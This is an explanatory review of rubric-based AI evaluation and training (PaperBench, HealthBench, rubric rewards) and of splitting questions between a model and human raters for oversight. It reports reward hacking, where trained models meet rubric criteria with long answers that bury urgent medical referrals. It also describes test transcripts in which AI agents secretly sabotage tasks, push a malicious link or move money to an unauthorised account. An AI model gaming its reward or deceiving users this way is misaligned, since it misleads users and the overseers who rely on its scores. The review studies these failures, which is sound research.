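OpenAI built two large rubric-based tests with experts in 2025. In one, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent has to reproduce the results of a machine learning paper without seeing the original code. The researchers split the task for each of 20 papers into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 leaves in total. They kept splitting until they thought an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes.

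A leaf scores 1 or 0, and each requirement above it gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. A leaf's influence on the final score is therefore its share of the weight among its siblings, multiplied by the corresponding share for each requirement above it. If a leaf has a quarter of the weight, its parent half and its grandparent a third, the leaf determines 1/24 of the final score.

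Even in a large rubric, whoever sets the weights only has to compare siblings, not thousands of leaves. The largest rubric has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 check whether the agent's code ran a particular step and only 22 check whether the results match the paper's. If all leaves counted equally, those 22 would make up about 1% of the score.

Two engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's original authors, which took weeks per paper. The team set the weights by hand, with the authors' advice, according to each requirement's importance rather than its difficulty. They acknowledge that many other versions of each rubric would be equally valid.

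Because the scores are averages, an agent gets credit for code that looks right even if it never produces the right result. OpenAI's model o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version that grades only the code and 24.4% on the full test, and its scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (0.48). One rule works as a veto, giving 0 to any run in which the agent used the original authors' code or another banned source. This happened in 10 of 646 runs.

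Grading one attempt takes an expert tens of hours, so a model grades each leaf instead. To test this, the team graded five partial replications by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83 against these grades, compared with 0.49 for random marking and 1 for a perfect judge. F1 falls when a judge credits requirements that the human graders rejected, or the reverse. The model cost about $66 per attempt, against an estimated $1,200 for an expert. The team treated the human grades as correct, so the 0.83 does not show how often two experts would agree.

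### HealthBench: criteria from physicians

In OpenAI's other test, HealthBench, a model replies to the last message in each of 5,000 health conversations. The test was built with help from 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' page on a public version of it. Each conversation has its own checklist, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* counts 48,562 criteria in total. Physicians wrote the checklists, and each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound.

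No single fault disqualifies an answer. An answer that earned all 60 available points but lost 10 for a dangerous mistake would still score 83%. The checklists also favour thorough answers, since 39% of the criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern clear communication. This may partly explain why physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 13%. Physicians with access to OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 48%, about the same as the models alone.

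HealthBench gives a better idea than PaperBench of how far experts agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of models' answers on 34 widely used criteria. At least two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as the judge, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

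OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians were more likely to disagree when a conversation left out information or was ambiguous, but not when the medical evidence was uncertain. Better-written conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because missing information explained just 3%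 of it.

A different judge can also change the total, even with the same weights. When Inspect Evals ran 250 of the hardest conversations with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper. Differences in the sample and settings may explain some of this gap.

### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them this way for medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each of about 40,000 questions, a model read a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

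The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Training then made the answers with above-average scores more likely. The team compared two ways of producing those scores:

- With explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.8.
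- With implicit aggregation, the judge sees the answer and all the criteria together and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

The table shows the trained models' scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| How the judge scored answers in training | HealthBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no criteria | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Weighted sum, criteria by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
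| One rating, criteria by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Weighted sum, criteria by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| One rating, criteria by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The holistic rating did better in all four comparisons, by about 2 and 5.5 points on HealthBench and by 5 and 6 points on GPQA. The GPQA scores varied by several points between runs, so the HealthBench results are probably more reliable. They are also more surprising, because HealthBench itself uses a weighted sum. The 28% improvement in Gunjal and colleagues' summary is over a rating without criteria, not over the weighted sum.

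The weights were an untuned default, so better ones might have narrowed the gap. But the holistic judge seemed to work just as well without weights. In a separate experiment, leaving them out of its instructions changed the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 37.6%. The criteria, however, had to fit the question. A weighted sum over the same four general criteria for every question scored 24.7%, no better than a rating with no criteria.

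### Meeting the criteria without giving a better answer

A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without serving the rubric's purpose, which is a form of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hacking caused by a judge that gives undeserved credit from hacking caused by a rubric that leaves something out.

To study the judge, they again used GPT-4o-mini to score answers in training, and had a panel of three stronger models check its scores. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit. In medicine, all three panel models rejected 39% of these new credits at the start and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

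The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they assumed a point the answer never stated, or when the answer was only on roughly the right topic. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Even with a strong judge, training improved medical answers by the rubric's standard but lowered their scores on other qualities. A panel of three models compared answers from before and after training. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it could not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

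Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than to list every way it could go wrong. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Training led answers to meet 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the other criteria. The team notes that these patterns do not prove the cause. The panel was also made up only of models, which may share blind spots.

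### The same criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that much of the damage comes from adding up the marks. Its medical experiments trained several copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the same questions. Most of the comparisons kept the criteria word for word and changed only how the marks were combined.

A separate model scored the results on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

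| How the model was trained | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One holistic score with all criteria in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a veto | 36.8 | 35.0 |

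Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting model's reply to a user who wrote only "My baby has a fever" resembled the invented Answer B. It was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. The model trained with rewritten groups used 5,300 characters and met both.

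The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

Grouping changes what is worth learning. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, one more percentage point on any of them is worth the same, so the model may as well polish the easy ones. If all three must hold, the chance of earning the group's points is

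0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162.

An extra percentage point on the hard criterion now adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points to that chance, which is four and a half times the 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 points added by an extra percentage point on an easy criterion.

Putting every criterion into one group goes too far, because the answers in about two-thirds of the sets then got identical scores and the model could learn nothing from those sets. Giving partial credit within each group produced almost the same appropriateness (36.3), so strictness does not seem essential. The vetoes, which covered faults such as delaying urgent care, added only 2.3 points, which could be noise.

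None of these rules brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, partly because the groups' scores are still added together, so a longer answer can earn more. The untrained model also had an advantage on this measure because its cautious answers left out most of what the coverage criteria required. A simpler method, imitating example answers published with the same rubrics, did better than the untrained model on both measures. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as the best rubric training, but the model then did worse on medical and science exam questions.

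The effect also depends on the subject. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness in science and dialogue as well, but raised it by 16 points in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them as groups recovered 7.5. Many science criteria required a derivation, so the model couldn't satisfy them just by mentioning a term.

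### Changing the criteria and the weights

Other remedies still add up the scores but change the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) updates the rubric during training based on the model's answers, so that new criteria can cover faults that appear only once the model starts optimizing for the score. Changing the rubric during training makes the standard harder to inspect, because the criteria that shaped the final model differ from those approved at the start.

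*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its answers to one fixed list. To detect reward hacking, it compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family, on questions unlike those in training. A growing gap suggests that the model has learned to exploit the training judge. However, this check would miss the problem with the weighted sum if both judges correctly applied an incomplete list.

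Developers can also learn the weights from people's preferences or adjust them during training. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that the weights in a rubric may not match the criteria's real influence. That influence is

weight × (average mark when an answer meets the criterion − average mark when it doesn't).

Suppose two criteria in a rubric have equal weights. The judge credits the first in 95% of the answers that meet it and 5% of those that don't, a difference of 0.90. The second is vaguer, and the judge credits it in 70% of the answers that meet it and 40% of those that don't, a difference of 0.30. Meeting the first criterion therefore raises the average score three times as much as meeting the second, although anyone reading the rubric would think they counted equally.

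Correcting for this made the results worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. Their judge gave each criterion a score on a continuous scale, and they rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same influence. The share of answer sets that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. When a judge can barely tell whether an answer meets a criterion, stretching its scores also magnifies the random errors in them.

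They had more success capping how far any one criterion can separate two answers. A cap stops one extreme mark from deciding the ranking, but it would also weaken a criterion that should decide it, such as whether the answer advises getting help for the baby.

### Fixed weights or a holistic verdict

The main argument for fixed weights is that people can inspect and argue about them. In PaperBench, a paper's author can object that a requirement has too much weight, and a developer who doubts a score can trace it to particular leaves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also favours explicit criteria, because compressing many goals into one score makes it easy for a model to succeed by superficial means. But a weighted sum still gives the model a single number to learn from, and in the medical experiments that was enough for training to favour long answers over appropriate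 ones.

A holistic judge can notice the aspirin and a referral buried two thousand characters into a reply. It did better than the weighted sum both in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Kuncel and colleagues found the reverse in hiring. The difference is probably partly because nobody had tuned the rubric weights on past results. A model in training also gets thousands of attempts to find answers that exploit the formula, far more than most job applicants get.

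Those results do not support using a holistic judge without any criteria. In the table from *Rubrics as Rewards*, training with such a judge produced the lowest HealthBench score among the trained models. Judges without criteria can also contradict each other. Two models compared science answers from before and after training on the weighted sum, without seeing a rubric. One preferred the answers from before training in 1% of pairs, and the other in 90%. Neither judge gave marks on separate criteria, which a person could have checked to see what the two disagreed about.

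Starace and colleagues point out that a more reliable judge can handle broader requirements, which would save much of the work of writing thousands of leaves. With broader requirements, though, more of the decisions about what matters would be made by the judge as it reads the answer, rather than set out in a list that experts have approved. Part-to-whole generalisation would then depend less on the formula and more on whether the judge's priorities match the experts'.

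Fixed weights have a clear advantage for a public test such as PaperBench, because outsiders need to be able to challenge the result and the agents never see the rubric. For training, the evidence so far favours a judge that sees all the criteria and scores the whole answer. Developers can still have the judge mark each criterion separately for the record. Answer B would then stand out because its total is high but its overall rating is low, and a person could read it to find out why.

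## Dividing sub-questions between a model and human raters

In subtask delegation, a model splits a question into parts, answers those it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. With a rubric, by contrast, the same judge assesses every criterion. Delegation should direct human effort to where the model needs it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and lay raters they recruited online.

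### Who answers what

Each question goes through four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks.
2. It answers each subtask and gives its confidence in the answer, from 0 to 1.
3. A person has to answer every subtask where that confidence is below 0.8, and may correct the others.
4. GPT-5-mini takes all the answers, its own and the person's, and writes a final answer.

The model therefore chooses the sub-questions, decides who answers them and combines the results. It made an average of 8.86 subtasks per question and sent 20% of them to people, or fewer than two per question.

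Xu and colleagues collected human answers for 191 questions on which the model had especially low confidence. They used 69 of these to tune their settings and tested the method on the other 122. The table shows the number of correct answers, using the majority answer where several people responded.

| Dataset | Items | People alone | Model alone | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search: facts to look up online | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
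| QuALITY: questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE): expert questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench: logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA: advanced science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Compared with people working alone, delegation raised scores by 25 percentage points on QuALITY, 18 on HLE and 10 on FACTS Search, but lowered them by 41.7 on GPQA. These differences come from very few items. The three gains reflect eight more correct answers in total, and the GPQA loss reflects five fewer.

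FACTS Search is the best case for the method, because delegation beat both people and the model on it. Many of its questions require looking up several facts in sequence. For example, to find out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, you look up the year and then the election. The model sent nearly half of these subtasks to raters, who could search for each fact separately.

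Human judgement contributed little to the gain on QuALITY. The model sent only 0.5% of the QuALITY subtasks to people, and delegation did exactly as well as the model alone. Delegation probably beat unassisted people because they had to find the answer in a long story themselves.

GPQA questions often need several kinds of expert knowledge, which the raters lacked. On some questions, the model answered every subtask itself with a confidence of at least 0.90 and still reached the wrong final answer. The score for people alone may be too high because the right answer was always the first option, which helped anyone inclined to pick it.

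In some logic puzzles, the subtasks translated each character's statement into formal logic but did not solve the puzzle, so the final call had to solve it.

### Ten subtasks about gardening

For the deception items, the question was whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini got 14 of the 17 right when it answered directly and none right with subtask delegation.

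In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tries to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this item into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds, which ground cover to plant and how to keep cats away. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another transcript, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all with high confidence, so none went to a person.

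The gardening answers could all be correct and still be useless for judging the tutor. The confidence threshold cannot detect this because it tests whether the model can answer a subtask, not whether the subtask is relevant. Raters could see the original question, but the form contained questions only about the subtasks.

A score of zero is worse than guessing, because always answering "no" would be right about the honest transcripts, which made up about a third of the three deception datasets. The final call may therefore often have produced something other than a verdict.

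### Two accounts of what raters saw

The paper is inconsistent about whether raters saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. They did according to its account of the method and the interface, but according to its analysis of over-reliance (trusting a model too much when it is wrong), they answered without seeing them.

Xu and colleagues use the second version to explain why delegation differed from top-2 assistance, a method in which raters saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Top-2 assistance raised raters' accuracy by 17.4 points on items the model got right on its own, but by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Delegation did not show this pattern, supposedly because raters had no model answers to copy.

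Another possible explanation is that delegation's errors on deception items could hide a tendency to agree with the model on the other items. Of the 46 items the model got right alone, 14 were deception items, and delegation got all 14 wrong.

The study was also too small to detect modest effects. On the full test set of 952 items, the best combination of people and model scored 0.4 points higher than the model alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which is just above the 5% false positive rate of a standard significance test.

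### Keeping the question in view

Shi and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then ran a larger study. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on their 3,957 items, and redesigned subtask delegation to preserve the original question. Their model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, first states the overall objective and explains how each subtask relates to it. It answers each subtask several times, and its confidence is the share of those answers that agree.

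Raters see the model's confident answers already filled in and can edit them. They answer the remaining subtasks themselves. The model then either splits the unresolved parts again or combines the answers into a final response for the rater to review. A person therefore makes the final decision, unlike in the earlier version.

The change seems to have helped raters detect deception. SHADE-Arena is a set of transcripts in which some AI agents secretly sabotage their task. Committees of three raters using the new version judged 71.7% of its 106 transcripts correctly, compared with about 61% for committees without help. In the earlier study, delegation got none of its six SHADE-Arena test items right, but those were among the items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and the newer study used a different model. Gemini, the model helping the committees, also scored 71.7% on its own.

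### More right answers, fewer corrections

Across all eight datasets, committee accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with the new version of delegation. But on items that Gemini got wrong by itself, committee accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Shi and colleagues were looking for complementarity, which means that people and a model together are more accurate than either is alone. This is possible only if they make different mistakes. Let A be 1 if the model answers an item correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let H be the same for the committee. Then

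Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0)

R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1).

Ω, the opportunity, is the share of items on which the committee could correct the model. R, the risk, is the share on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Now imagine a perfect selector that picks the right answer whenever either side has it. Its accuracy is the oracle ceiling,

O = Pr(A = 1) + Ω,

which exceeds the accuracy of the better side by whichever is smaller, Ω or R. (This oracle is unrelated to the one in debate, which stood for human judgement.)

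The study's results, rounded to 100 items of which Gemini gets 63 right, look like this:

| | Committee without help | Committee with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the committee is right (Ω) | 13 | 8 |
| Only Gemini is right (R) | 14 | 7 |
| Committee right in total | 62 | 64 |
| Oracle ceiling | 76 | 71 |

The committee gains two right answers overall because it makes seven fewer mistakes where Gemini was right but corrects five fewer of Gemini's mistakes. An overseer who already has Gemini's answers learns nothing new from the extra agreement and would have benefited from the five lost corrections.

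Nearly half of the gain in accuracy also came from a small part of the test. Accuracy on 120 questions about fairness between groups rose by more than 30 percentage points, which accounts for at least 36 of the about 79 additional right answers.

Some of the lost corrections may have been lucky guesses. In Attune, which supplies a fifth of the items, raters choose the better of two replies to a user, and the answer key records which reply the original user preferred. On the test items, committees without help matched the key 46% of the time and Gemini 49%, which is about chance. Two independent random guesses would still give an oracle ceiling of 75%, because at least one of them is right three times out of four, but no real selector could reach that ceiling. If raters who would otherwise guess copy Gemini instead, they correct its errors less often without losing any insight.

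Luck is less likely to explain the results on another dataset, where the question is whether a household robot should carry out a plan. On detailed unsafe plans, committees without help were right 89.7% of the time. With delegation, their accuracy on these plans fell to 84.9%, although accuracy on safe plans rose.

### What pre-filled answers can do

On CulturalBench, which supplies almost a third of the items, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing the model's work. They could accept a plausible answer in a moment, but to reject one they had to find out what was wrong with it.

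In one Attune item, a user asks whether studies have found that music has bad effects. Two replies make the same four points. One ends by asking whether these effects resemble what the user saw in a movie, and the other has a generic introduction and ending. The three raters without help chose the reply that mentions the movie, as the original user had. The raters with delegation saw these subtasks, each filled in with 100% confidence:

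- Does the user's prompt mention a movie? No.
- Does the first reply end with an irrelevant or invented reference? Yes.
- Which reply is better overall? The second.

All three raters chose the second reply. This time the original question was among the subtasks, but Gemini had already answered it. The raters did not see the earlier part of the conversation, where the movie may have come up, so their choice does not necessarily reflect bad reasoning.

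Pre-filled answers can also mislead raters when they give no verdict. One item asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a certain kind of producer. Gemini's final answer was right, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different pre-filled fact, such as the birth year of a different film-maker, and arrived at a different wrong director. One of them had the right name in the first round, with 60% confidence, but dropped it in the second.

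These examples suggest how assistance could have reduced the number of corrections, but the data cannot show that it did. Shi and colleagues collected ratings with and without assistance in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, compared with 43 who used delegation, so a few unusually careful people could have changed the result.

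Small choices in data processing also affected the comparison. On CulturalBench, the software at first discarded 25.8% of the ratings from people working without help because they had typed their answers in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the ratings made with delegation, because the form for those restricted what people could type. Correcting this removed most of delegation's apparent advantage on that dataset.

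### When to ask a person at all

A simpler way to divide the work is confidence-based routing, which leaves the question whole. The model's answer stands if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise people answer. The gain over the model alone is

share of questions sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the model's accuracy on them).

Sending an AI's least confident judgments to people improved accuracy in an earlier study of fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI fact-checker and human raters judge 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those 15% of sentences to the raters therefore raised overall accuracy by about 0.15 × 10.8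 = 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The team chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

The later studies did not repeat this success. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right and the model was wrong on 85 of 952 items, but the router sent only nine of those 85 to people. The model's average confidence on the other 76 was 0.70. On deception items, its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have helped. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the best routing rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

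Delegation can make routing harder. Raters who delegated reported higher confidence, so a router that compared their confidence with the model's chose them more often, even though they corrected fewer of the model's mistakes.

Another idea is to route questions by type. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception datasets, people noticed social manipulation that the model missed, such as attempts to get a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links that people missed. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into instructions for a model that assigns each question to a human or an AI, but this was about as accurate as using AI alone.

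As models improve, there may be fewer questions on which people are more accurate. In a discussion of the fact-checking study, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed on questions of value, because nothing counts as a human value unless people hold it. A commenter replied that people contradict themselves, and that an AI able to predict a committee's verdict would make the meeting unnecessary. Bridgers answered that people would still have to check whether the prediction was right. In Attune, neither people nor models could reliably tell which reply a user had preferred, so such predictions are still hard.

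### Evidence without a verdict

The fact-checking study also tested what to show raters once a sentence reaches them. Its AI assistant splits the sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence and selects quotations. It then explains whether the quotations support each claim and gives a verdict. The sentence counts as accurate only if all its claims do. For example, if the sentence is that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, one claim is that they contain it, and another is that the amount is a large part of what people need each day. The assistant finds a page that puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg and a database that lists 58.8 mg in 100 grams of strawberries.

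For the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, Jain and colleagues showed different groups of raters different parts of this output. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about this line of work, describes the aim as helping raters decide better without deferring to the assistant or ignoring it.

Only the version that showed raters the search results and quotations, without explanations or verdicts, achieved this. Where the AI's verdict was correct, these raters got 79.3% right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. Where the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as raters without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the explanations and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was correct, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted raters where it was wrong.

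In another version, raters saw two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts, like a one-round debate. This did not cause over-reliance, but it did not improve accuracy either. The raters may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other version.

Routing reached 91.3% accuracy overall with the quotations, two percentage points higher than without them. Some raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

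With a quotation, the rater draws the conclusion. A rater can see that 58.8 is more than 40 and notice if the page is about a different fruit. A pre-filled answer such as "Yes, 100%" states the conclusion and gives the rater less to check. The raters with quotations also judged the whole sentence, so they did the combining themselves, a step Xu and colleagues had left to the model. But fact-checking suits this approach unusually well because independent sources exist. In the gardening conversation, the only evidence is the transcript, and a model that selects passages from it could leave out the link.

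### Possible repairs

For deception items, Xu and colleagues suggest first identifying what kind of task an item is, then telling the model to write subtasks that evaluate the assistant's behaviour, such as checking whether the assistant's actions in a passage fit its stated goal. They also suggest showing raters the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. That would help when manipulation builds up gradually, and raters could still notice passages the model had not marked.

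Another proposal is to limit each question to five or six subtasks, one of which must be the step that decides the answer. The SHADE-Arena items averaged 13 subtasks, enough for a rater to lose track of how they fit together. Including the deciding step would have helped with the logic puzzles. In the Attune example, however, the subtasks already included that step, and Gemini had filled it in.

Xu and colleagues also propose asking raters how confident they are in each sub-answer, so that doubtful answers count for less in the final decision. This could backfire if seeing a pre-filled answer makes raters more confident, because answers copied from the model would then count for more.

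Shi and colleagues recommend testing two remedies for over-reliance: showing evidence instead of verdicts, and asking for a person's judgement before showing them the model's. The second would take much more work if applied to every subtask. In the study by Xu and colleagues, raters would have had to answer about nine subtasks per question instead of fewer than two. Asking only for a first verdict on the whole question would take less work, and would also ensure that raters still answer that question.

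Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right, but those who saw the AI's verdicts still relied on them too much.

A remedy that works at first may later stop working. In a later round of the fact-checking study, raters were more practised, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, did worse than those who had no help.
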